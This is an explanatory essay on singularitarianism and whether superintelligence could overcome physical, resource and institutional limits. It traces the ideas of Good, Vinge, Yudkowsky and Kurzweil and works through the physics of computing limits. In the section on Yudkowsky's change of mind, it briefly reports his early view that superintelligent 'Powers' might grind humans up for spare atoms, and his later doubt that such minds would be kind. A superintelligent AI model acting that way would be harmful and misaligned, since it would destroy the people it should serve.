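# Singularitarianism and the premise that enough intelligence removes physical and resource limits

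## What the premise says and which limits it concerns

Singularitarianism is the belief that superintelligence will probably arrive fairly soon and that people should act now to make it go well. A superintelligence is a system far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. The belief takes its name from "the singularity", a hypothetical turning point after which machines drive technological change faster than people can follow. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers explored the idea from the mid-twentieth century, and a small movement formed around it near 2000. By 2026, the heads of several large AI companies were using its vocabulary in public.

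Much singularitarian writing also assumes that a sufficiently intelligent system could get past limits set by physics, resources and biology. This premise often goes unstated. Heninger and Johnson remark in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023) that people often assume, without arguing for it, that the power of a superintelligence is "practically unbounded". Whether they are right depends on which limits they have in mind and how far past them the system is supposed to get.

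### Singularity, singularitarian, superintelligence

Futurists borrowed "singularity" from mathematics, where it means a point at which a quantity has no finite value. For example, 1/x grows without bound as x shrinks towards zero, and it has no value at zero. A few models of technological progress contain a singularity in this literal sense, with output reaching infinity at a finite date, which is called singular growth. Under exponential growth, output doubles at regular intervals but remains finite at every date.

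Most people use the word "singularity" loosely. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) compares its two best-known senses. For the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, machines of greater-than-human intelligence would speed up progress and create still more intelligent machines, until the old ways of understanding the world no longer applied. The futurist Ray Kurzweil added that humans would transcend their own biology by merging with computers. Kurzweil's sense includes part of the premise, but Vinge's does not obviously do so, since events could move beyond human understanding while every physical limit remained.

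In 2026 people used the word even more loosely. The founders of the payments company Stripe told their investors that the world had entered the singularity on January 1st, and the signs Stripe described to Kahn were commercial, such as a 50% year-on-year jump in new sign-ups. In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the singularity was under way. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) points out in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that Altman means a gradual change that begins while daily life still seems normal, whereas Kurzweil meant an unmistakable break. Altman's kind of singularity can be under way while wheat ripens and planning offices work at their usual pace, so his announcement provides very little evidence about the premise.

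The meaning of "Singularitarian" has changed too. A writer called Mark Plus coined the word, according to *Singularitarianism*, a wiki entry on the discussion forum LessWrong. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, then narrowed it to people who think the creation of greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and who work towards it. Believing that a singularity was likely was not enough. Later writers dropped most of these conditions. The definition at the head of this section is wider than Yudkowsky's in one respect, since it includes people who would rather slow the development of such intelligence.

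The name "Singularitarianism" covers a forecast (superintelligence will come soon) and a programme (act so that it goes well), and neither contains the premise. If a machine better than every living scientist appears in 2030 and a cancer trial still takes six years, the forecast was right and much of the premise was wrong. The premise could also be true and the forecast wrong, if nobody manages to build the machine for five centuries. News that AI systems are improving quickly is direct evidence about the forecast, but it is evidence about the premise only where those systems have reached a limit and somebody has recorded what happened.

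Yudkowsky went further and held that the programme should hardly depend on the premise. Some singularitarians expected only very fast economic growth and an end to poverty, while others expected every human to own a private network of universes joined by wormholes. Yudkowsky thought both groups should divide their efforts in about the same way. This is questionable, because if a superintelligence has to wait for factories and experiments, people have more time to notice and correct mistakes, and some precautions become worth more than others. But Yudkowsky also insisted that the singularity was a "natural, non-mystical" event, caused by somebody pressing a button rather than chanting a spell. This is useful because it makes the premise a claim about causes, which physics, engineering and economics can examine.

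Of the three words, "superintelligence" has the most stable meaning. AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, a mind that thinks far better than people do in "virtually all domains of interest". A chess program doesn't qualify because it is far better than any human only at chess. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of a bill introduced in the US Congress, sets a lower bar and includes systems that merely match human performance across a broad range of tasks. Heninger and Johnson set a much higher one, arbitrarily great cognitive ability and computing power within the laws of physics. Their choice is sensible because whatever such a system cannot do, no lesser system can do either. Most of these definitions compare the machine with people, and none settles how much of the world it could change.

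### Strong, moderate and weak forms

In its strong form, the premise is that even the laws of nature as now known would not bind a superintelligence, so that it could, for example, build a spacecraft that travels faster than light. AISafety.info's *What could a superintelligent AI do* sets out the argument for taking this seriously, which is that physics has been wrong before. Newton's theory of gravity fitted a great many observations until astronomers and physicists found cases where it failed, and Einstein's theory replaced it. A superintelligence might find the next such failure and exploit it. That is a reasonable point, but relativity kept Newton's predictions nearly intact wherever people had tested them well, and it added a universal speed limit that Newton's mechanics did not have. New physics can therefore add limits as well as remove them, and a superintelligence could exploit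 an exception to the known laws only if one exists.

The moderate form of the premise is that enough intelligence would quickly remove every limit except the laws of nature. An example might be completing a Dyson sphere, a swarm or shell of solar collectors surrounding the sun, within a few decades of the first superintelligence. No known law of nature rules this out. The gap between what people do today and what the laws of physics allow is called headroom, and in this case it is immense. For the moderate form to be true, though, the limits must also fall quickly.

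One argument for the moderate form starts from the speed of thought. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that a transistor can switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. Even if it took a thousand transistor operations, one after another, to do the work of a single neural spike, a digital mind on existing hardware could think ten thousand times faster than a person (a billion divided by a hundred, then by a thousand). The assumptions deliberately favor the neuron, and the conclusion seems reasonable as a claim about what physics permits, but it concerns only the speed of thinking. A laboratory result that takes three months would still take three months, although such a mind would experience the wait as two and a half thousand years.

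The weak form of the premise is that present practice is far below the physical limits and that intelligence would close part of the gap, at a pace that also depends on other inputs. For example, a superintelligence could design a much better battery in an afternoon, but people and machines would then spend years building the mines and plants to make it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, takes a view of this kind in *Machines of Loving Grace*, which rejects both the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world in seconds or days and the idea that it would add very little. This form is weak in the logical sense, but the change it describes could still be large. Amodei thinks that a much larger supply of talented researchers could make the most important kinds of biological discovery arrive ten or more times as fast.

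### Five kinds of limit

What a clever machine can do about a limit depends on what holds the limit in place.

**Laws of nature** apply everywhere. Nothing carries a signal faster than light, and no engine produces more energy than it takes in. Good design can bring a machine close to these limits, but not past them unless our current understanding of the laws is wrong.

A **stock** is the amount of something that exists at a given moment, such as the fuel in a tank. A **flow** is an amount per unit of time, such as sunlight, which delivers roughly a kilowatt to each square metre that faces the midday sun under a clear sky. Better engineering can get more use out of each litre or kilowatt, find a substitute, or open a new mine, but it cannot burn more fuel than exists.

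**Time** limits anything that has to happen in sequence. Wheat takes a season to ripen, whether a farmer plants one field or a thousand. Builders have to lay a factory's foundations before they put up its walls. The length of a job depends on the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, and extra workers, human or artificial, shorten that chain only if they find a way to remove a step. Amodei includes experiments on cells and animals here because they run at their own speed, and often each one has to finish before anyone knows what the next should be.

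**Information and computation** set two different limits. Sometimes the data do not exist. Nobody measured the air temperature over the middle of the Pacific on a given morning in 1600, and good reasoning can narrow the range but cannot determine the exact temperature. In Amodei's example, particle physicists have many ingenious theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and it is unclear whether superintelligent physicists would do drastically better until they had built a bigger accelerator. In other cases all the data are available but the computation would take too long, as with listing every possible game of chess. Chaotic systems are subject to both limits. Small errors in measuring the current positions of three orbiting bodies grow so fast that even vastly more precise measurements extend predictions only slightly further ahead.

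**Human institutions** include permits, clinical trials, courts, budgets and habits. People made them and can change them, but many bad rules have outlasted the people who recognized their faults. Unlike the other kinds of limit, institutions bind only a system that respects them. Amodei has in mind an AI that shares human aims and would not want to break laws or harm anyone. A system without such scruples could skip a clinical trial, but it would still have to wait the months the drug takes to work and find out whether it does.

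### Bottlenecks and substitution

Most projects face several of these limits at once. A solar farm needs sunlight, glass and copper, a year or so of construction, and a permit to connect to the grid, and clearing one obstacle tends to expose another. A bottleneck is an input whose scarcity limits the result however plentiful the other inputs are. Amodei gives the example of an air force that is short of planes, where hiring more pilots doesn't help much.

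Superintelligence would make one input, thinking, enormously plentiful. The value of that depends on how easily thinking can replace other inputs. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is how readily producers swap one input for another when relative prices change. Suppose the price of copper rises by one percent relative to aluminium. The elasticity is above one if manufacturers change the ratio in which they use the two metals by more than one percent, and below one if they change it by less. It is close to zero for pilots and planes, because neither can do the other's job.

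If the elasticity is below one, the scarce input puts a ceiling on output, so unlimited thinking combined with a fixed number of laboratories yields a finite amount of science. If it is one or higher, output has no ceiling and keeps rising as long as the plentiful input does. A ceiling can be very high, so an elasticity below one does not by itself mean that progress would stop near the present level.

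The number can also change over time. Amodei expects the other inputs to limit intelligence heavily at first, and expects intelligence to get around more of them later, for instance by developing cell cultures that can replace live animals in some experiments. The weak and moderate forms differ largely over how long that takes, and also over which input is scarcest. *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (Marginal Revolution, 2024) agrees with much of Amodei's essay but expects slower progress, because it regards human imperfections and legal and institutional constraints as more binding than he does.

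### Proved, conjectured and current limits

A proved limit follows by deduction from stated assumptions. For example, no player, however intelligent, can force a win at noughts and crosses against an opponent who makes no mistakes, as anyone can confirm by checking every possible game. This is why Arbital's *Superintelligent* allows a superintelligence to be merely "optimal" in some domains. Physicists have similar proofs, called no-go theorems. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) explains that such a theorem shows that a set of assumptions cannot all be true together with a theory's predictions, so at least one assumption must be rejected. Intelligence cannot get around a valid proof, but an assumption may be false, and *No-Go Theorems and the Foundations of Quantum Physics* (2019) warns that a proof from doubtful assumptions leaves its conclusion doubtful too. The light-speed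 limit is therefore only as secure as relativity, which rests on observation.

A conjectured limit is one that experts believe in without a proof. AISafety.info's *How powerful would a superintelligence become?* includes one such limit among its fundamental limits on any mind. It says that no mind can solve NP-hard problems, a large family of difficult search problems, in a number of steps that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. Most specialists have long believed this, but nobody has proved it. Aaronson (2026) reported that a related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was disproved in October 2026, when an OpenAI model found a faster method for a standard logic puzzle called 3SAT. The new method's running time still grows almost exponentially, so the hardest large puzzles remain out of reach.

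A merely current limit is something nobody can do yet, and people easily mistake it for a physical law. Amodei's examples of apparently unbreakable physical limits include the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information and the number of transistors that fit reliably on a square centimetre of chip. The minimum energy follows from thermodynamics. Transistor density also has some final limit, but any particular figure depends on how engineers build the transistor and has changed many times.

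Hossenfelder (2010) argues in *At the Frontier of Knowledge* that physicists cannot ultimately determine what is possible. This is probably the best argument for the strong form of the premise, but it is weak. It means we cannot be certain that a known limit is final, but it gives no reason to expect that the limit will be overcome.

### Where critics and defenders miss each other

Critics often attack the strong form, but most defenders today hold the moderate or the weak one. *Resources for Chapter 6*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists "Even a superintelligence can't break the laws of physics" among the objections that the book addresses. Many defenders readily accept this point. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, for example, says that a superintelligence might refine physics but would very likely not overturn the known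 laws, and would still be bound by conservation of energy.

Defenders grant this but argue that it barely weakens their case, because people are bad at telling the impossible from the astonishing. *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low* gives the example of Trevor Rainbolt, who correctly placed a photograph of nothing but blue sky in Indonesia. This is a good example of what skill can extract from data that look empty, so it supports the weak form where information is concerned. However, the picture must have contained a clue, unless he made a lucky guess, and the feat required no fuel, construction or waiting.

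A critic who cites the speed of light against the moderate form is therefore refuting a claim that its defenders did not make. Defenders can also be mistaken if they treat the moderate form as established because physics leaves a lot of room for improvement. Physics usually does, but that doesn't establish how many years, how much material or how many failed experiments the improvement would take.

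## How the premise took shape, 1965 to 2005

No single text founded the premise. Futurists put it together over forty years, and the earliest of them wrote very little about physical limits.

### Good's last invention

Histories of the premise usually start with an argument that the British mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965 and that Vinge (1993) quotes at length. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that somebody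 would build one in the twentieth century.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Good left implicit the step in which each new machine repeats the process. Even with that step filled in, the argument does not amount to any form of the premise. The phrase "last invention" concerns who would do the inventing from then on, and leaves open what they could invent and how soon anyone could use it. Good would still have been right if ultraintelligent machines had designed every power station since 1995 and each station had still taken eight years to build.

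Good counted the design of machines as an intellectual activity, but much of that work is not intellectual. Chip designers wait months for a factory to send back the first samples, and then find faults that nobody predicted. If design includes the waiting and the testing, a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity has surpassed them at only part of design. Anyone who argues that Good's intelligence explosion would transform the physical world has to account for the rest, usually by assuming that enough intelligence removes physical and resource limits.

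### The Extropians and boundless expansion

The Extropians, a movement of technological optimists that formed in California in the late 1980s around the philosopher Max More, had "boundless expansion" as one of their early principles. In the *Extropian Principles* they promised to "challenge natural and traditional limitations on our possibilities", called it absurd to accept a natural lifespan meekly, and expected life to spread from the Earth into the cosmos. They also saw "no shortage of resources to allow growth".

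Most of this is a list of aims, but the remark about resources is a factual claim, and whether it holds depends on how long the growth lasts. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts. If that rate rose by 2% a year, it would match the sun's entire output in roughly fifteen hundred years. The Extropians were right that there is room for centuries of growth, but growth at a steady percentage rate cannot be boundless.

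Their position resembles the moderate form, except that they relied on science and technology in general rather than on superintelligence, and they set no deadline. More's later writing was more cautious. *Principles of Extropy* (More, 2003) offered a framework for "continuously improving the human condition" and explained that "extropy", the word for a system's intelligence, order, vitality and drive to improve, was a metaphor, not a real force. Something can improve continuously without ever passing a given limit, so this wording hardly commits More to the premise.

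### Vinge's million years

In his 1993 essay for a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor, Vinge gave a timetable for Good's intelligence explosion. He expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, whether through computers, networks, links between people and machines, or biology. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He came closest to the premise when he wrote that developments people had expected only in "a million years" (if ever) would "likely happen in the next century".

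This is a claim about pace, and it roughly fits the moderate form. Vinge put "a million years" in quotation marks and used it as a figure of speech for the very distant future, not as a calculation. He also did not specify which developments he meant, and the words "if ever" allow two readings. Known physics allows developments such as settling other planets, but the claim becomes the strong form if he included things that people expected never to happen because a law of nature forbids them.

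Vinge also considered that the singularity might never happen, either because the brain is far more powerful than most researchers thought or because machines cannot think at all. In that case, he predicted, computer hardware would stop improving much in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work that further improvements required. People would enjoy a golden age, but progress would end. In this scenario progress stops for lack of design talent, rather than because of the cost of factories or the size of atoms. Someone who attributes stagnation to a shortage of intelligence will naturally expect abundant intelligence to cure it. However, Vinge did not argue that design talent was the main bottleneck, and he based his case for rapid change after the singularity on an analogy with the way human foresight outpaced natural selection.

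Vinge saw that faster thinking has limits. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of a dog's life, would ever reach a human insight. He suspected that the important difference would be in the kind of mind, not its speed, and admitted that it was hard to say what such a mind would be like. He had "only analogies" for what would happen a month or two, or even a day or two, after its arrival, and these give the million-year sentence rather thin support.

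### Yudkowsky and infinity

On 16 November 1996, Yudkowsky, then seventeen, went much further on the Extropians' mailing list. He argued that a smarter being is better at inventing still smarter beings, and "that's why everything goes to infinity". The economist Robin Hanson objected that improvements might get harder so quickly that each would take longer than the one before. Yudkowsky answered that if computers did the research, and their power doubled after every two years of research as they experienced it, each doubling would take half as long as the one before and computing power would become infinite within four years.

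Taken literally, this is the strong form, because no known physics allows a finite machine to perform infinitely many calculations in a second. It is also the plainest statement of that form in these early texts. A later version of the argument included a date, 2021. *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005) quoted that version and compared it with a joke forecast in which Elvis impersonators, multiplying at their current rate, would make up a third of the world's population by 2019. The comparison is fair, since both extrapolations leave out whatever would run short.

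Two days after the exchange with Hanson, Yudkowsky announced "Staring into the Singularity", an essay meant to emphasize the "utter incomprehensibility" of beings smarter than humans. Its most often repeated line is that problems are hard only relative to a level of intelligence. This is false as a general rule, because a problem whose data no longer exist remains hard at every level of intelligence.

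The rule makes better sense as a claim about understanding, the subject of the passages Yudkowsky quoted from the essay that December. He defined smartness by what a mind finds obvious, what it can comprehend and what it can invent. In a "Perceptual Transcend", everything a mind could once invent becomes obvious, and everything it could once comprehend becomes obvious in retrospect. Such a mind could take in all of human knowledge at once, as people take in a picture. None of this concerns fuel, factories or waiting. Another member of the list doubted even the claim about minds, arguing that the curve might "plateau at some universal point".

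In *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002), Yudkowsky argued that a smarter mind would not run out of problems, because a jump in intelligence makes the old ones look like a single problem but opens up a larger space of new ones.

In *The Singularitarian Principles* of 2000, Yudkowsky was bolder about the physical world. He hoped for an "Apotheosis" in which every human being would keep growing forever, not merely for a billion years. He noted that the universe would become unliveable in a few hundred billion years "in the absence of intelligent intervention", which implies that intelligence might be able to prevent that. This leans towards the strong form, although he wrote that the Apotheosis might be unattainable. His most common explanation was that superintelligences might have no particular reason to be fond of humanity, so his doubts were much more about their motives than their abilities.

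These hopes are also in tension with the 1996 essay. If nobody can comprehend what a superintelligence would do, nobody can know that it could keep people alive forever. Yudkowsky recognized a related puzzle in the absence of any sign of other intelligent life. If intelligent species regularly produce minds that can spread across the universe, some should have reached Earth by now. He confessed that he could think of no outcome for an intelligent species, from complete success to complete failure, that fitted this absence. The absence is one of the few observations that bear on the premise at the scale of galaxies, though it does not refute the premise, since intelligent life may be very rare.

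### Kurzweil's universe

*The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) gave the fullest early statement of the premise and reached a much larger audience. It predicted that the growth of information technology would carry human and machine intelligence together into the cosmos. In the opening chapter, *The Six Epochs*, Kurzweil wrote that intelligence would first make optimal use of the matter and energy near the Earth for computation. It would then spread outwards, soon at the fastest speed at which information can travel, until it had "saturated" the entire universe.

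He held the moderate form of the premise on resources. He dismissed the worry that longer lives would exhaust the Earth's materials, because he expected nanotechnology and AI to create wealth on a comparable scale. He wrote that in the 2020s, manufacturing devices based on nanotechnology would be able to make almost any physical product from cheap raw materials and information. By December 2026 nobody had built such a device, though his forecasts about machine intelligence had been much more accurate. Since the device was supposed to remove a limit on matter, its absence shows that computing can advance without equal progress in controlling matter, though it does not settle what a superintelligence could do.

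Kurzweil also equated thinking time with progress. He wrote that if scientists became a million times more intelligent and worked a million times faster, an hour would yield a century of progress. A million hours is about 114 years, so the speed-up alone accounts for the century, and the calculation allows no time for building or testing anything.

He was more careful about the laws of nature. He wrote that the singularity would not reach infinite levels of anything measurable, and that the universe could apparently support only about 10⁹⁰ calculations per second, or perhaps 10¹²⁰ on some more speculative theories. He called getting past the speed of light "highly speculative", but he saw hints that it might be possible and thought that a future civilization would exploit even subtle exceptions if they existed. He also thought that if there were a way to colonize other universes, a vast intelligence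 would probably find it and could then exceed any finite limit.

These claims are conditional. Kurzweil claimed only that intelligence would get around the speed-of-light limit if a way existed. Even that is doubtful, because a way might exist but be unusable, for instance if it took more energy than a galaxy contains. By 2026 no experiment had sent a signal faster than light.

Kurzweil expected civilization to reach 10⁶⁰ calculations per second by 2099. The ceiling for the whole universe, 10⁹⁰, is 10³⁰ times higher, or about a hundred doublings. He assumed that computing power would double about once a year, so civilization would need the universe's entire capacity by around 2200. Light that left the Earth in 2099 would by then have travelled about a thousandth of the width of the Milky Way. Either the growth slows drastically or the speed of light is not a limit. Kurzweil accepted this,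 writing that the universe would fill quickly or slowly depending on whether the limit holds. But in the same chapter he claimed that machines would augment their capacities "without limit".

### Whether critics attribute the premise fairly

Few singularitarians expected to break the laws of physics, though Yudkowsky did in November 1996. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularized molecular nanotechnology, devoted a chapter of *Engines of Creation* (1986) to the limits to growth. Bostrom accepted physical ceilings in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). Kurzweil, now the person most associated with the singularity, thought a literal singularity unlikely. Ord cites a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec in which Kurzweil preferred equations whose growth never reaches infinity, because he could not see how "infinite information processing" could come from a finite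 world. Ord is not sure that anyone who models self-improving AI today believes in the infinities either. Modellers usually expect their equations to stop matching reality before growth becomes infinite.

It is fairer to criticize the moderate form of the premise, which accepts physical limits. Accepting a limit barely constrains a futurist's predictions when the limit is as high as Kurzweil's. He calculated that a one-kilogram computer could in principle outperform all living human brains ten thousand trillion times over. Kurzweil relied mainly on trends, and Vinge on analogies, to argue how quickly anyone could approach such a limit. Drexler at least proposed machinery that engineers and chemists could examine.

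Still, not every singularitarian can be assumed to hold the moderate form. Yudkowsky's definition did not require it, and Kurzweil's was even looser, covering anyone who understood the singularity and had reflected on what it meant for their own life.

### The charge of religion

Other critics leave the physics aside and object that the idea is religious. The charge is almost as old as the movement. The mailing-list thread in which Yudkowsky defended his essay in December 1996 was titled "Singularity-worship". The best-known version came from the science journalist John Horgan, who wrote in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008 that the singularity was "a religious rather than a scientific vision". Horgan borrowed the novelist Ken MacLeod's phrase "the rapture for nerds" and argued that engineers and scientists should work on poverty, climate change and disease instead of indulging in escapist fantasies.

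Kurzweil replied that his predictions came from data showing that computing technology had grown exponentially for a long time, and that his critics were wrong because they expected progress to follow a straight line. This defends his forecast well, but does little to support the premise that enough intelligence removes physical and resource limits. A century of data on the price of computation contains no information about whether signals can travel faster than light, and little about how fast anyone can build a mine. Gordon Moore, the engineer who described the most famous of these trends, did not expect the singularity to happen, and Kurzweil himself opened the epilogue of his book with Moore's remark that "no exponential is forever".

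Horgan's charge also has a weakness, because it concerns why people believe in the singularity, not whether they are right. People can badly want something that turns out to be possible, as they did with flight. Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* traces the wish to escape natural limits back to the Greek myths, including that of Daedalus, who extended human abilities by engineering rather than magic. Yudkowsky tried to keep religion out of the movement's plans. He wrote in the *Principles* that people with religious motives were welcome as long as their beliefs did not show up in the "engineering details", and he denied that anyone, himself included, had authority over other singularitarians.

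The charge does apply where a wish replaces evidence. One contributor to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* warned that the faith in faster calculation as a source of knowledge and power was only the latest phase of a long history. The contributor then professed belief in a coming singularity because weapons of mass destruction were spreading, people urgently needed more wisdom, and the alternative was "simply too awful to accept". These are only reasons to hope for a singularity. Kurzweil's claim that an intelligent universe is the universe's "destiny" has a similar problem, since he offers trends that point that way but nothing that guarantees the outcome.

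### What Yudkowsky changed his mind about

In 1996 Yudkowsky was confident that the Powers, as he called superhuman minds, "will be ethical and they won't knock us off". He reasoned that a sufficiently intelligent mind would question all its goals, including the ones its makers had built in, and would look for a goal that needed no further justification. He thought the Powers would know if human lives had objective meaning, and if human lives had none, he did not mind, "ethically speaking", whether the Powers ground people up for spare atoms. He therefore advised reaching the singularity as fast as possible.

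Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, and within eight months he had begun to worry that high intelligence would not automatically bring benevolence. In the revised *Principles* of April 2001, he recalled that he had once been sure a superintelligent mind would be super-ethical. He still thought this was probably true, but no longer knew whether such ethics would look anything like kindness or love. He shifted his focus from building a powerful AI quickly to building a "Friendly" one. In the old mailing-list thread, he had already written that smartness is the ability to solve a problem, while ethics concerns which problem to solve. A mind could therefore be extremely good at solving problems and still choose ones whose solutions would be disastrous for people.

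He was no longer sure that such a mind would be kind, but his estimate of what it could do changed much less. He still expected it to be overwhelmingly powerful. He and Nate Soares titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

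## Physical limits on computing and energy, 1961 to 2026

Kurzweil took his limits on computation from physicists, who had begun to work them out in 1961, four years before Good published his argument about ultraintelligent machines. They wanted to know how fast any machine could compute and how little energy it could use, regardless of who designed it. Similar reasoning applies to energy use more broadly, where the limits are closer than their size suggests.

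### The cost of erasing a bit

Landauer (1961), in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process*, asked whether a computer has to give off heat. He pictured a bit as a particle in one of two hollows separated by a hump, with the left hollow for 0 and the right for 1. If you know which hollow the particle is in, moving it need not use up any energy, because you can push it over the hump and recover the energy as you slow it down on the far side. But a computer that resets a bit to 1 does the same thing whatever the bit held before, and afterwards the old value can't be recovered from the bit.

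Resetting a bit releases heat because it reduces the bit's possible states from two to one. Entropy is k times the natural logarithm of the number of possible states, where k is Boltzmann's constant, so the reset lowers the bit's entropy by k ln 2. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much. At absolute temperature T, they must absorb at least kT ln 2 of heat to do so. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

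Landauer added that his reasoning did not guarantee that any real device could reach this minimum. The notebook entry *Landauer's Principle* (2016) calls the result "somewhat disputed". The philosopher of science John Norton, who doubts it, points out that random thermal motion would disrupt the tiny devices assumed in the theory. His objection doesn't support hopes of beating the limit, since it suggests that real machines must give off more heat than the minimum.

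Another way around the limit is to stop erasing information. Landauer doubted that a machine that never erased anything could be useful, because it would fill up with leftovers from intermediate steps. Bennett (1973), in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, showed that a computer could clear these leftovers without erasing them, essentially by running its steps backwards. This takes about twice as many steps and perhaps a great deal of temporary storage, but such a "reversible" computer could in principle use less than kT ln 2 per operation. It would still have to erase some information. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, explained that correcting an error means discarding the wrong value, and that a machine that deals with the outside world keeps taking in information it cannot undo.

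Good design can get around much of Landauer's limit, but only because the limit applies to erasing information rather than to all computation.

### Headroom in ordinary silicon

The Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, performs about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second on 16-bit numbers and draws 700 watts, or about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that a 16-bit multiplier has roughly 4,800 transistors. If each transistor erased one bit per operation, the Landauer minimum would be about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules. The H100 uses about 50,000 times that much energy.

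Chips of the present kind could close only part of that gap. Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated how much by adding the energy needed to switch transistors to the energy needed to charge the wires between them. A transistor that has to hold its state reliably needs ten to a hundred times the Landauer minimum, and they allowed for 30 to 3,000 switches in each 4-bit operation. The energy used in the wires is hard to reduce, because the charge a centimetre of wire takes at a given voltage has hardly changed in well over a decade. They found that current leaking through idle transistors would be small enough to ignore.

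They then drew each quantity at random from its plausible range, many times over. The central estimate was 207 times the efficiency of the H100, with an uncertainty of about a factor of five either way, so the headroom could easily be forty-fold or a thousand-fold. (They quote the Landauer minimum as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which omits the ln 2, but the slip disappears inside ranges this wide.)

The efficiency of such chips has been doubling about every 2.7 years. At that pace, a 207-fold gain would take until about 2044, and if the trend has held since 2023, roughly a hundredfold gain remained at the end of 2026. The estimate leaves out reversible logic, light in place of wires, and memory that also computes, which are presumably where a superintelligence would start if it wanted better hardware.

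The human brain runs on about 20 watts. Nobody knows how many operations it performs per second, and estimates differ by factors of thousands. If the number is 10¹⁵, the brain matches an H100 while using a thirty-fifth of the power, and silicon at the efficiency limit estimated by Ho and colleagues would be about six times as efficient as a brain. On that estimate, the brain is decent evidence that much of the possible improvement over current chips is achievable, since evolution has already produced something that efficient.

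### The most that a kilogram can compute

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd (2000) calculated how fast a computer could run given its energy, regardless of how it might be built. Under quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a clearly different state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Every logical operation involves such a change, so a computer with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second. By E = mc², one kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which gives a limit of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Splitting the energy among more components doesn't change the total, because each component then runs more slowly.

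Reaching that limit would mean turning all of the computer's matter into energy. Lloyd compared the result to a thermonuclear explosion and thought "packaging issues alone" made reaching the limit unlikely. Cooling would be even harder. Even if fewer than one operation in ten billion went wrong, clearing the errors would require the laptop-sized machine to take in and give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about the output of the Sun. Lloyd concluded that the computer would have to run below the limit.

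Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter is more useful. If each atomic nucleus in a kilogram stored one bit, and the bits changed as fast as the normal forces between electrons and nuclei allow, the kilogram could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second and store about 10²⁵ bits. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated in *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992) that fewer than 10¹⁵ bits could encode a human brain, so the kilogram could hold ten billion encoded brains. Lloyd noted, however, that reading even 10²³ bits through a single fast channel would take thousands of years.

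An H100 and its board weigh very roughly a kilogram. If each arithmetic operation counts as 4,800 elementary steps, the chip performs about 5 × 10¹⁸ steps a second. Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter is about 2 × 10²¹ times higher. Kurzweil's claim that a one-kilogram computer could outperform all living human brains is based on this kind of number. The known laws of physics do not forbid such a computer, but nobody has a design for one, and Lloyd warned that his limits might never be reached, however ingenious the designers became.

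### Bigger computers wait longer and run hotter

Engineers who cannot make a computer denser can make it larger, but no signal inside it can travel faster than light. Light travels only 16 centimetres in one clock cycle of an H100.

Sandberg compared machines by dividing the time a signal takes to cross them by the time of one basic step. A nerve signal crosses the brain in about a millisecond, roughly the time a neuron needs for one step, so the ratio is about one. The human mind acts as a whole on a timescale of around a tenth of a second. A mind that did so with signals travelling at light speed could be 30,000 kilometres across, a little over twice the width of the Earth. But if it thought ten thousand times faster, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a digital mind could, it could be no more than three kilometres across. It could be larger if it left quick decisions to its parts. Sandberg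 pointed out that brains already do this, and that their highest levels think more slowly than the rest as a result.

Heat also limits how large a computer can be. A sphere twice as wide has eight times the volume producing heat but only four times the surface to lose it from. Sandberg calculated that a solid sphere able to withstand 1,000 kelvin could have a radius of at most 170 kilometres if it gave off one watt per cubic metre, and 170 metres if it gave off a kilowatt per cubic metre. A sphere is the worst possible shape for losing heat, and radiators would help a great deal.

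Planet-sized computers, known as Jupiter brains, were a favourite of futurists at the time. Bradbury (1999), in *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, called the idea obsolete because something the size of Jupiter could not use all of a star's power without melting. To radiate the Sun's output, a computer with Jupiter's surface area would have to be at about 18,000 kelvin, three times as hot as the Sun's surface. A computer using all that power would have to be spread out to stay cool enough, so signals would take longer to cross it.

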